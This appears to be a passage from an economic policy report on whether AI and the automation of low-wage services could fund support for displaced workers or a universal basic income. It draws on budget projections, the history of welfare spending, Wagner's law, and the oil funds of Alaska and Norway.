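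*The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a simulation from KfW, Germany's state development bank, relies more on taxes. It finds that 0.4 percentage points of extra growth would lower the debt in 2056 from 185 to 139 percent of GDP. Bales assumes that revenue rises by 1.53 percent for every 1 percent of extra GDP, as people move into higher tax brackets. If GDP were 16 percent higher, this assumption would add about 1.5 percent of GDP to revenue, beyond what revenue would bring if it grew only in line with GDP. The CBO estimates this addition at 0.14 percent of GDP. That is consistent with revenue rising by 1.07 percent for every 1 percent of extra GDP, a figure Lustig and colleagues also give, so Bales's result is probably too optimistic.

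Interest rates could change all of these results. Faster growth usually raises rates because firms want to borrow more for investment. Dynan and colleagues calculate that the debt would be another 12 points lower if rates didn't rise. Bales keeps rates constant in his main simulation. In a second version, which he calls extreme, they fall from 4.3 to 3.1 percent, and the debt reaches only 113 percent of GDP. Lustig and colleagues cite a study that offers slight evidence for a fall. It looked at 17 releases of new AI models, around which the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell by an average of 0.07 percentage points within three days. But the rate may have fallen because investors decided that AI would add less to growth than they had hoped.

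### Support for displaced workers in the Yale projections

The Budget Lab at Yale University modeled productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. It took the 2.5 percent rate from a survey of economists and technologists. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the model's results for 2035.

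| Scenario | Debt in 2035, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| AI surge, everyone finds work | 100 |
| AI surge, many people leave the labour force, $5,500 a year in support for each | 108 |
| AI surge, many people leave the labour force, about $42,400 a year in support for each | 112 |

The lower amount is what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher is what it spends per retired person. Angelo (2026) presents the result in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis* as a choice between stopping the rise in debt and supporting displaced workers.

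But support seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Raising it by $36,900 a person adds debt equal to 4 percentage points of GDP, so cutting the last $5,500 would save only about 0.6 points. If the government gave displaced workers nothing, the debt would still reach about 107 percent of GDP. The other 7 points of added debt come from having fewer people at work, which lowers both GDP and tax revenue.

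The government would lose less tax revenue if the displaced workers were cleaners and cashiers, who earn about half the average wage and pay little tax. But supporting each of them would cost about as much as supporting anyone else, or more if they had no savings and qualified for more programmes.

Yale's amounts also help estimate the cost of support missing from Dynan and colleagues' scenario of mass job loss. Supporting 10 million people would cost between $56 billion and $430 billion a year, or 0.2 to 1.4 percent of today's GDP. If the number of jobless people rose steadily to 10 million over 30 years, supporting them would add about 3 to 21 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio, before interest. Faster growth would still leave the ratio lower than in the CBO's forecast, but the higher amount would offset more than two fifths of the improvement.

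### Other costs of an AI boom

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. They then subtract costs that are particular to AI, which together take back more than half of the gain. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the gain at $2.2 trillion in 2036 and lists what could reduce it:

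- Better medicine keeps 3 million more people of retirement age alive, and they draw pensions and use Medicare.
- Income moves from wages to profits, which pay less tax.
- Six million fewer people work, and many of them claim benefits.
- Higher interest rates add $60 billion a year to the cost of the debt.
- Military competition over AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

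The loss is more than half of $2.2 trillion, or at least $1.1 trillion. At Yale's figure of $42,400 a person, the additional retired people would cost about $130 billion a year and the people without work about $250 billion. Interest and defence would add roughly another $100 billion. These items account for less than half of the loss, so most of the rest is probably lost tax revenue. Automating low-wage services would lose much less tax revenue, because their workers and employers together pay at most 4 percent of federal revenue. It is also unlikely to lengthen many lives or lead to an arms race that raises defence spending.

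Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, starts from a smaller gain. She calculates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise revenue by $834 billion in 2036, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Her optimistic scenario yields about $1 trillion in new revenue, plus small savings on government staff. Supporting displaced workers would cost about $250 billion, and higher interest rates would cost $240 billion, four times the figure Bove reports. Some savings on interest would bring the remainder to about $600 billion. She expects a $4.4 trillion deficit that year, assuming Congress continues its present policies.

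Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that growth might balance the budget without any change in policy. Riedl estimates that this would require productivity growth to rise permanently from 1.5 to about 5.5 percent a year. Automating all low-wage services over ten years would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year, and only during those ten years.

Some estimates are less favorable. Third Way, an American think tank, reports a cautious projection in which AI lowers the deficit by only 0.3 percent of GDP by 2035. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner describes a model in which productivity grows 0.9 percentage points faster but the deficit still grows, because interest rates and health costs rise. This is possible because health care is subject to cost disease, meaning its costs rise as productivity grows elsewhere in the economy, but all the other projections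 here show some improvement.

The outlook in other rich countries is similar. A Reuters story in The News reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects its members' debt to rise from 110 percent of output to about 150 percent in 2036. An AI boom that also created jobs would lower the 2036 figure by 10 points.

### What a million displaced low-wage workers would cost

None of these projections is about low-wage workers, but the rules of existing programmes give a rough idea of what supporting them would cost. The next table shows the cost to federal and state budgets if a million people like the single, childless cashier in the tax example, who earns $31,000, lost their jobs and none found another. The Medicaid figure is based on about $8,000 a year per adult, and the table leaves out any tax on the employers' savings.

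| Cost per million people | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit, half the wage for 26 weeks | $7.8 billion | none |
| Food assistance, once unemployment benefit ends | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Medicaid | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Lost federal tax | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Total | $23.9 billion | $17.9 billion |

The true cost could be lower because many people would not get these benefits. Adults without children can generally receive food assistance for only three months in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. A similar rule for many adults on Medicaid is due to start in 2027, and some states don't offer Medicaid to most childless adults. A cashier who never works again could therefore cost the government little more than her lost taxes, because she would receive almost nothing.

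Benefits for some older workers would cost more. A displaced cleaner with a bad back might qualify for disability insurance, which at her former wage would pay about $19,000 a year until retirement age. Adding public health insurance could bring the total to around $30,000 a year, much closer to Yale's higher amount.

Most displaced workers find other jobs, but often worse ones. Dynan and colleagues review a large body of research in which people who lose their jobs earn less for years afterwards. In one study they cite, J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attribute nearly half of this loss to new technology, because people whose skills no longer fit their occupation move to lower-paid ones. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years after telephone exchanges switched to automatic equipment, their former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.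 A cashier has less specialised skill to lose than an operator did, but a smaller drop in pay would also be enough to make work no longer worthwhile for her.

Suppose that out of every million displaced workers, 600,000 find a job at the same pay after three months, 250,000 find one at $25,000 after six months, and 150,000 never work again. The government would pay about $5.4 billion in one-time unemployment benefits. After that, it would lose $0.4 billion a year in tax from the workers on lower pay and $2.7 billion a year in benefits and lost tax for those without work, for a lasting cost of about $3.1 billion a year per million displaced workers.

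If machines took over all 28.9 million low-wage service jobs, the lasting cost would be about $90 billion a year. The next table subtracts this from the earlier estimates of how federal revenue would change with a 50 percent cost saving. Those estimates assumed that every displaced worker found an equally good job.

| Yearly effect on the budget after support | Capital taxed 15 points less than labour | Capital and labour taxed equally |
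|---|---|---|
| No new capital | −$150 billion | +$15 billion |
| Ample new capital | +$80 billion | +$200 billion |

The extra revenue covers the cost of displaced workers in three of the four cases, though only barely in one. The result is sensitive to the share of displaced workers who never work again. If that share were a third instead of 15 percent, the lasting cost would rise to about $180 billion a year, and the $80 billion surplus would become a small deficit.

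These sums also include only the help the government offers now. Paying unemployment benefit for a year instead of 26 weeks would cost up to another $7.8 billion per million people. The longer benefit would give them more time to retrain, but Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that people search harder for work when their benefits are about to run out.

Wage insurance avoids part of this problem because it pays people only after they have taken a new job. For up to two years, an American programme paid half the difference between old and new wages to workers aged 50 or older who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It closed to people who lost their jobs after June 2022. At that rate, a cashier who went from $31,000 to $25,000 would receive $3,000 a year. In the worked case, wage insurance with no age limit would cost $0.75 billion a year per million displaced workers. Economists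 who studied the old programme found that eligible workers were more likely to find work than similar ineligible workers, and that the two groups had about the same long-run earnings.

Many American training programmes have done little for the people who took part. Programmes that choose applicants carefully and prepare them for industries with unfilled jobs have raised earnings substantially, but it isn't clear that they would work for millions of people at once.

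### What a universal basic income would cost

In sense (c) of the claim, automation pays for something new, such as a UBI. Paying $3,000 a year to each of 250 million adults would cost $750 billion, or 2.4 percent of GDP. Paying them each $12,000, which is below the poverty line for a single person, would cost $3 trillion, or 9.7 percent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 for every person, including children, would cost more than $5 trillion, about as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

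These are gross costs. Supporters of a UBI often reply that the net cost is much lower, because many people would pay back their own UBI through higher taxes. The table below illustrates this with five groups of 50 million adults each. The incomes are invented, but their spread is roughly realistic. A flat 15 percent tax on all of these incomes pays for a UBI of $12,000.

| Average income | UBI | Extra tax | Net effect |
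|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $1,500 | +$10,500 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $4,500 | +$7,500 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 | +$4,500 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $230,000 | $12,000 | $34,500 | −$22,500 |

The gross cost is $3 trillion, of which only about $1.1 trillion moves from richer to poorer people. The net figure better measures what the richest group gives up, but the government still has to raise everyone's tax rate by 15 points, and some people would respond by working less or hiding income. A UBI of $3,000 would require a 3.75 percent tax, and the net transfer would be about $280 billion.

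Letting the UBI replace existing benefits would also lower its cost. If it counted toward Social Security pensions, a $12,000 UBI would cost roughly $750 billion less, but most pensioners would gain nothing from it. A review by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that a UBI would give a much larger share of the money to childless adults who are neither old nor disabled than existing benefits do. Replacing programmes for the poor with a UBI would therefore leave many current recipients worse off.

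The next table compares the gross cost with the projected gains, all as shares of GDP.

| Yearly gain | Share of GDP | Part of a $3,000 UBI it covers | Part of a $12,000 UBI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage services: revenue left after support ($80 billion case) | 0.3% | 11% | 3% |
| Low-wage services: all the extra output, at a 50% cost saving | 1.8% | 72% | 18% |
| Riedl: new tax revenue from AI in 2036 | 1.8% | 74% | 19% |
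| Harris and colleagues: before the costs of AI | 4.8% | all of it | 49% |
| Harris and colleagues: after the costs of AI | 2.2% or less | 89% or less | 22% or less |

Revenue from automated low-wage services would pay each adult about $320 a year in the $80 billion case. Even if the government took the entire gain in output, it could not pay for a UBI of $3,000 without raising other taxes. The wider AI boom would raise more revenue, but only one row of the table covers the smaller UBI and none covers the larger one. Riedl likewise concludes that the combined cost of displaced workers and a universal benefit of $3,000 would exceed the new revenue. All of these comparisons assume that the government uses none of the gain to reduce its existing deficit.

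A rich country could still have a UBI if voters accepted the taxes. The flat tax in the example works without any automation, and a $543 billion rise in output would make it easier to bear. But even with automation gains of this size, the government would have to raise those taxes.

How a government pays for a UBI would matter more if AI did most work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) study an economy in which machines can do every essential task and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers and robots. A UBI that depended on wage taxes would then lose its funding, and one that rose only with prices would fall increasingly behind the owners' incomes. Growiec et al. recommend paying for a UBI with taxes on capital and raising it in line with capital income. If robots take over only low-wage services, most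 income still comes from wages, so a UBI could still be funded by wage taxes and rise with prices.

### How productive AI would have to be to fund a UBI

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the question around in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* and asked how productive AI would have to be before its profits could pay for a UBI worth 11 percent of GDP. His answer is a threshold:

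γ* = [ (B ÷ Y) ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ) ]^σ

The symbols mean the following:

- γ* is how productive AI has to be at the tasks it can automate, as a multiple of automation before AI.
- B ÷ Y is the cost of the UBI as a share of GDP.
- Θ is the share of AI profits that the government collects through taxes or ownership, about 15 percent at present.
- c is the share of those profits that goes on running costs and following regulations.
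- α is the share of all tasks that machines can do.
- A is the general level of technology.
- κ is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.66 in the central case, and ρ is (σ − 1) ÷ σ, or about −0.5.

With these values, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. Given the uncertainty in the inputs, that threshold could be between 5 and 7. If the government collected a third of the profits instead of 15 percent, the threshold would drop to 3.2. For a smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP, it would be 3.3 with a 15 percent share of profits and 1.9 with a third.

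Nayebi holds the set of tasks fixed, so AI creates no new jobs in his model, and he assumes the capital stock has had time to adjust. He leaves out the existing deficit and the cost of supporting displaced workers. Monopoly lowers the threshold in his model because it turns more of the gain into profits that a government can tax. He doesn't consider this a reason to recommend monopolies, because they also raise prices and make customers dependent on them.

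The multiples depend on how the model represents better AI. Tasks in the model are hard to substitute for one another, so when machines made a task cheaper, people would normally spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the machine owners' share would shrink. Nayebi avoids this by letting automated tasks count for more in the economy as γ rises. But in his equation, raising γ with the same machines and workers lowers total output. It has much the same effect as spreading the existing machines over more tasks, which is a strange way to represent better AI. A multiple of 5.6 is therefore a poor guide to how good a robot or an AI model would have to be.

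The condition behind the formula is more useful, and it doesn't depend on how the model treats γ:

Θ × (1 − c) × machines' share of national income ≥ cost of the UBI as a share of GDP

If the government collects 15 percent of the profits, the machines' share of GDP has to be at least 73 percent to pay for a UBI of 11 percent of GDP, even if the machines cost nothing to run. If it collects a third, their share has to be at least 33 percent.

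Revenue from automating low-wage services would fall far short of either figure, because wages for the work machines could take over total only 3.5 percent of GDP. If half of that went to running the machines and the government collected a third of the rest, each adult would get about $720 a year. Better robots could cut the running costs, but even eliminating them would only double the payment. For it to rise further, people would have to spend a much larger share of their income on meals, cleaning and care, or the government would have to take more of the profits.

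## Whether past productivity growth led to larger transfers

The sixth premise is that governments spend the extra money on welfare. Rich countries have had more than a century of productivity growth, and their budgets show what governments did with the extra income. Very little of that growth came from automating low-wage services, so the budgets are evidence of how governments use extra income in general.

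### A century of social spending

Social spending, as usually measured, covers public pensions, health care, housing support, and benefits for families, the disabled and the unemployed, but not schools. The economic historian Peter Lindert compiled figures on it for 25 countries from 1820 to 2010 in *Social spending and the welfare state*. The last column of the table gives estimates by Angus Maddison, another economic historian, which are rounded here.

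| Social spending, percent of GDP | 1910 | 1930 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 | Output per person in 2010, as a multiple of 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 5 |
| France | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 31.0 | 7 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 8 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 19.4 | 6 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 21.3 | 17 |

Over the whole century, every country became much richer and spent a much larger share of its income on welfare. Real social spending per American rose about 200-fold, but it would have risen only sixfold if its share of income had stayed at the 1910 level. Lindert (2009), in the *Findings* chapter of his book *Growing Public*, adds that social spending accounts for most of the growth of government relative to GDP over two centuries, well ahead of defence. These trends are good evidence for the sixth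 premise, at least over the very long run.

The timing gives less support to the idea that productivity growth led to larger transfers. British output per person more than doubled between 1820 and 1910, but social spending fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP, largely because Parliament cut aid to the poor in 1834. The share of American GDP spent on social programs did not change between 1910 and 1930, although the country grew richer. It then jumped to 6.2 percent by 1940, after a decade of depression in which output per person rose by only about an eighth.

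The claim that productivity growth leads to larger transfers fits best from 1950 to 1980, when output and social spending both grew fast in Europe and Japan. After that, the two stopped growing together. In *The Good Society*, Kenworthy (2024) looks at replacement rates, which measure a benefit as a percentage of the person's previous earnings. In most rich countries these rose until the mid-1980s and have been roughly flat since, though output per person has kept growing.

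### Wagner's law

The German economist Adolph Wagner predicted in the nineteenth century that governments would spend a growing share of national income as societies got richer. Economists test this with the income elasticity of government spending, ε, which is the percentage by which spending rises when income rises by 1 percent. The share of income that the government spends then changes as follows:

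new share ÷ old share = (new income ÷ old income)^(ε − 1)

Wagner's law holds if ε is above 1. When income doubles, an elasticity of 1.2 raises the government's share of GDP by 15 percent, for example from 20 to 23 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share falls from 20 to about 14 percent, although the government still spends 41 percent more in real terms.

A comparison of countries at one point in time supports Wagner. Among 70 countries in 2010, Lindert found a correlation of 0.77 between income per person and social spending as a share of GDP. But the correlation disappeared for part of the period between 1840 and 1960, because Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States grew rich while spending little on welfare.

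Panel studies, which follow many countries over several years, have produced conflicting results on Wagner's law. *Wagner's law and governments' functions* covers 61 economies from 1995 to 2015 and finds evidence for the law more often in advanced economies than in emerging ones. Even there, the result depends on the kind of spending and the form of the equation. Other economists find that the law holds mainly in poorer countries.

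Part of the difficulty is that income and spending affect each other. Public schools and hospitals can make a country richer, and a recession lowers income and increases the number of people who claim benefits. The OECD's *Social spending* reports that the average member country spent 20 percent of GDP on social programmes in 2019 and 23 percent in 2020, when the pandemic had lowered national incomes.

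Brückner, Chong and Gradstein (2011), in *Estimating Income Elasticity of Government Expenditures*, avoided much of this problem by using changes in the world price of oil, which make some countries richer and others poorer for reasons that have little to do with their own budgets. They estimated an elasticity of between 0.25 and 0.5 in the short run, and a larger one, still below 1, in the long run. These estimates are low even though oil money goes straight to the government in many exporting countries, which should exaggerate the response.

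By the earlier estimate, automating all low-wage services at half the cost would raise American output by 1.8 percent. If federal spending, now $7.4 trillion a year, grew in proportion to output (an elasticity of 1), it would rise by about $130 billion. With the short-run estimates from oil prices, it would rise by $33 billion to $67 billion, and only some of that would go to welfare. A gain from robots may have different effects from a gain from oil, but the study gives no reason to expect governments to spend more than a proportional share.

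### Equally productive countries with different benefits

If productivity determined how generous welfare is, equally productive countries would have similar benefits. The next table compares output per hour in 2023, as listed by Mental Floss, with public social spending in 2024 from the OECD's *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025).

| Country | Output per hour worked | Public social spending, percent of GDP |
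|---|---|---|
| Denmark | $99 | 26.4 |
| Switzerland | $99 | 16.0 |
| United States | $97 | 19.8 |
| France | $88 | 30.6 |

Of the four countries, France spends the largest share and has the lowest productivity. Poland spends 23.1 percent, more than the United States, although its output per hour in 2024 was $52, compared with $84 in the United States (OECD figures, in 2020 prices).

If US social spending were the same share of GDP as Denmark's, it would be about $2 trillion a year higher. That is nearly four times the $543 billion in extra output from automating all low-wage services at half the cost. Americans could have Danish levels of social spending without further automation if they voted for the taxes.

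Accounting explains some of the gap. Denmark taxes the generous benefits it pays, and recovered 7.1 percent of GDP this way in 2021, according to the OECD. American employers also spend heavily on health insurance and pensions. Kenworthy calculates that public spending after tax, plus private spending, came to 29 percent of American GDP in 2017, which made the United States one of the top spenders. But private benefits go mostly to well-paid employees of large firms. A displaced cashier would get little from them, so public spending is the better measure for this claim.

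A larger share of GDP also doesn't always mean larger benefits. DREES's *The share of GDP devoted to social protection expenditure rises again*, from the French health ministry's statistics office, shows that Denmark spends more per person on social protection than France, after adjusting for prices. France spends a larger share of its income, but its income per person is lower. Productivity therefore affects how much people receive, even though it doesn't determine the share of income a country spends on them.

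In *Growing Public*, Lindert examined whether generous welfare eventually makes a country less productive. Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025) summarises his conclusion that the net cost of social programmes to national output has been virtually zero. Denmark's output per hour fits that conclusion, but evidence from a few rich countries can't prove it for every kind of benefit.

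### Real benefits and shares of GDP in the United States

The American record shows that benefits can grow in real terms without growing as a share of GDP.

Federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades, according to Dynan and colleagues. CBO expects it to be 17.5 percent of GDP in 2026, close to the 50-year average of 17.3 percent. But Steuerle calculates in *Five Decades Of Unsustainable Debt Growth* that revenue per person, adjusted for inflation, rose from $6,414 in 1974 to $15,555 in 2025. Spending per person rose faster, from $6,564 to $20,831, and borrowing paid for a quarter of that year's spending. Some of the growth in benefits therefore came from debt rather than from the proceeds of higher productivity.

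Cash and medical benefits have followed a similar path. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Great “Transfer”-mation* (2024) reports that total transfers rose in real terms in 47 of the past 52 years, but rose as a share of personal income in only 32. So in at least 15 of those years, transfers grew no faster than personal income.

Transfers' share of personal income did rise over the whole period, from 8 percent in 1970 to almost 18 percent in 2022. Economic Innovation Group's *The Great Transfer-mation*, a shorter presentation of the research, attributes the rise to an ageing population, rising health costs and slow growth in people's other earnings. For the claim to hold, income growth would have to raise transfers, but their share rose partly because other earnings grew slowly.

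The increase went almost entirely to pensions and health care. The Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Mandatory Spending* (2016) attributes the growth of Social Security relative to GDP to wider coverage, an older population and changes in benefits, and notes that Medicare and Medicaid have grown since Congress created them in 1965. Dynan and colleagues found that spending on all other benefit programmes combined shows no trend relative to GDP over six decades.

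Apart from Medicaid, displaced workers under retirement age rely mostly on the programmes whose share didn't grow. CBO (2026) puts federal spending on income security, which includes food assistance and unemployment benefit, at $397 billion in 2025, compared with $3.4 trillion for Social Security and the major health programmes. If income security kept its share of GDP after low-wage services were fully automated at half the cost, annual spending on it would rise by about $7 billion, or $28 for each of the country's 250 million adults.

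Economist Writing Every Day's *Income Growth Since 1966 in the US* describes more hopeful findings from a working paper by Coleman and Weisbach. They found that real incomes after taxes and transfers have grown by roughly 250 percent at every income level since 1966. Market incomes grew fastest at the top, so taxes and transfers must have evened out the gains. This is probably the best American evidence that government can spread the gains from economic growth through its budget. But part of the gain for poor people came as health care such as Medicaid, which they can't use to pay the rent.

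All of this required policy decisions. Dynan and colleagues list expansions of Medicaid, subsidies for health insurance and tax credits for low-paid families, all of which reduced inequality. They also list the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025, which increased it. Real median income is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, which seems to have made higher taxes easier to bear, but few voters support them.

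### Why transfers grew

Automation should lead to more welfare if societies choose more of it simply because they are richer, but it may not if transfers grew for other reasons. Economists and historians have proposed at least five overlapping causes of that growth.

**Ageing.** Spending on the old can be split into two parts:

pension spending ÷ GDP = share of people aged 65 and over × (pension spending per old person ÷ GDP per person)

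In Britain, according to Lindert's figures, old people's share of the population almost tripled between 1910 and 2010, from 5.7 to 16.2 percent. Pension spending per old person rose about sixfold, from 7 to 40 percent of average income. In France, old people's share of the population doubled, while pension spending per old person rose 26-fold relative to average income. Ageing alone therefore explains less than half of the century's growth in pension spending relative to national income, although it may also have led to larger pensions by giving old people more votes.

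Ageing explains much more of the growth since the 1980s. Kenworthy attributes most of the recent rise in old-age spending to the growing number of pensioners, since pensions have not become more generous relative to wages. In Germany and Sweden, spending per old person has fallen relative to other people's incomes, though it has not been cut in real terms. This is an example of sense (a) of the claim, because pensioners are better off than before but get a smaller share of the gains.

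Britain cut poor relief in 1834, when few men and no women could vote, and introduced public pensions in 1908, after most men had gained the vote. Our World in Data's *The Rise Of Social Spending (1880-1930)* describes a study by Lindert which found that democracy, demography and religion raised social transfers more than income growth did in that period.

Voting could spread the gains from automation, according to a well-known model by the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard. Suppose a government taxes all income at 10 percent and divides the money equally. If the average income is $90,000 and the voter in the middle earns $60,000, that voter pays $6,000, receives $9,000 and gains $3,000. If automation then raises the average to $100,000 but leaves the middle voter's income unchanged, the gain grows to $4,000. Rising inequality should therefore make a majority want more redistribution.

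The evidence that democracy or inequality leads governments to spend more on transfers as incomes rise is weak. Lindert notes that countries with more inequality before tax tend to spend less on welfare. Brückner and colleagues found that neither democracy nor inequality made government spending respond more strongly to income. High social spending also doesn't require democracy, since the Soviet Union spent about 18 percent of GDP on social programs in 1960, more than almost any Western country.

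Kenworthy links low public spending in the United States to weak unions, the lack of a true left-wing party, distrust of big government, and a political system that gives opponents many chances to block a law. Denmark, where about two thirds of employees belong to a union, fits this explanation. France fits less well, because only about a tenth of its employees are union members, much as in the United States. But French unions help run parts of the social insurance system, so membership may understate their influence.

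The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that wars get people used to high taxes, which governments then keep and spend on other things. Between 1940 and 1950, social spending rose from 4.8 to 10.9 percent of GDP in Britain and from 2.5 to 11.3 percent in France. But it also rose from 5.0 to 8.7 percent in Sweden, which stayed neutral. In the United States, federal revenue roughly doubled as a share of GDP over the decade, but social spending fell from 6.2 to 5.8 percent because much of the new money went to defence.

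Kenworthy argues that rising income itself leads to larger transfers. Richer people buy more insurance, richer countries do so through their governments, and both become more willing to pay for fairness. This fits the long-run growth of transfers and the gap between rich and poor countries, but it doesn't explain why transfers have levelled off since the 1980s. People may want only so much insurance, or ageing may have used up the money that would otherwise have made benefits more generous.

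Larger transfers probably required higher income, since no country in 1910 could have afforded today's pensions and hospitals, but higher income was not enough on its own. Automation would raise income without adding voters or strengthening unions, so it would provide only one of the conditions under which transfers grew in the past.

### Oil money in Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both received large sums from oil within a few years and put part of the money into public funds. People often cite them as models for sharing the wealth from automation.

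Alaska owns the land under its largest oil field. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

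The dividend has been popular. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But the state constitution protects only the fund's principal. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that legislators and the governor could set the amount each year. Since then the dividend has competed for money with schools and other services in a state that abolished its personal income tax in 1980. The fund had grown to more than $80 billion by 2025, but that year's payment was $1,000, the same as in 1982 and worth less than a third as much after inflation.

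Norway has taken a larger share of its oil income and doesn't pay it out to individuals. The government taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns stakes in the fields and in the largest oil company. It puts this income into a fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Under a rule from 2001, governments aim to spend only the fund's expected real return, now set at 3 percent a year. That money goes into the general budget and pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of spending.

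Norway began building its welfare state before it produced any oil, and its oil fund has since helped to pay for benefits that voters had already chosen. The country was already among the higher spenders in Lindert's figures for 1910, and it set up its national insurance system in 1967. According to the OECD, it spent 24.1 percent of GDP on social programmes in 2024, less than Denmark and Sweden, which have hardly any oil wealth. Because oil makes Norway's GDP larger, that share buys more than it would elsewhere.

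Where institutions are weaker, resource income may not reach households. Nigeria has exported oil for more than half a century, but Lindert puts its 2010 social spending at 0.6 percent of GDP.

The two funds show that a government can turn a windfall into lasting public income, which Alaska shares through a cash payment to everyone. But both governments had a claim to the oil before anyone pumped it, and oil fields can't move abroad. Restaurants and robot makers already own their machines, so a government would have to tax them or buy shares to get similar income. Even with public ownership, Alaska's dividend has depended on a yearly political decision.

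### Voters and regions exposed to automation

People who lose from automation might demand a share of the gains, and surveys give this idea some support. In data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, the political scientists Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that people in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more likely to favour redistribution.

Experiments have been less encouraging. Baobao Zhang found that telling Americans about the threat automation poses to jobs did not increase their support for redistribution. In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that workers worried about automation were more inclined to slow it down than to ask for compensation. People in routine jobs may therefore favour redistribution for reasons other than fear of automation, such as low pay.

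But studies of elections have linked automation to support for the right. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose work was more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 rose more in American districts with more robots. Some right-wing parties defend pensions and health care, so a vote for them isn't necessarily a vote against welfare. Trump, however, signed the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025, so in that case the political reaction to automation didn't lead to larger transfers.

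Workers exposed to automation receive more from existing programmes, but far less than they lose. James Bessen and colleagues followed Dutch workers whose employers invested heavily in automation. Over five years, these workers lost about a tenth of one year's pay on average, and benefits replaced only part of it, even though the Netherlands has a generous welfare state. The study covers services as well as factories, so it is more relevant here than most research on robots.

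The closest good evidence for the United States comes from trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared regions that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $550 per adult, while transfers rose by about $58 per person. Transfers replaced roughly a tenth of the lost wages. National output may well have risen at the same time, but the regions that lost wages received little of that gain through transfers.

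The loss of low-wage service jobs might produce an even weaker political response than factory closures did. Those closures hit particular towns, whose representatives had a reason to act. Cashiers and cleaners work everywhere, so their job losses would be spread across the country, and poorly paid people vote less often than others.

Delay is another risk. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the debate about Chinese imports took place only after the damage to workers and towns had set in. They add that if the gains from AI go mainly to owners of capital, waiting could make some policies impossible, because those owners would have more power to resist them. They suggest, among other things, passing laws in advance that take effect automatically, such as help for displaced workers once unemployment stays above a set level, or public purchases of shares once capital's share of income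 passes a threshold. These measures would then start without another vote, and opponents would have to get Congress to repeal the law to stop them.
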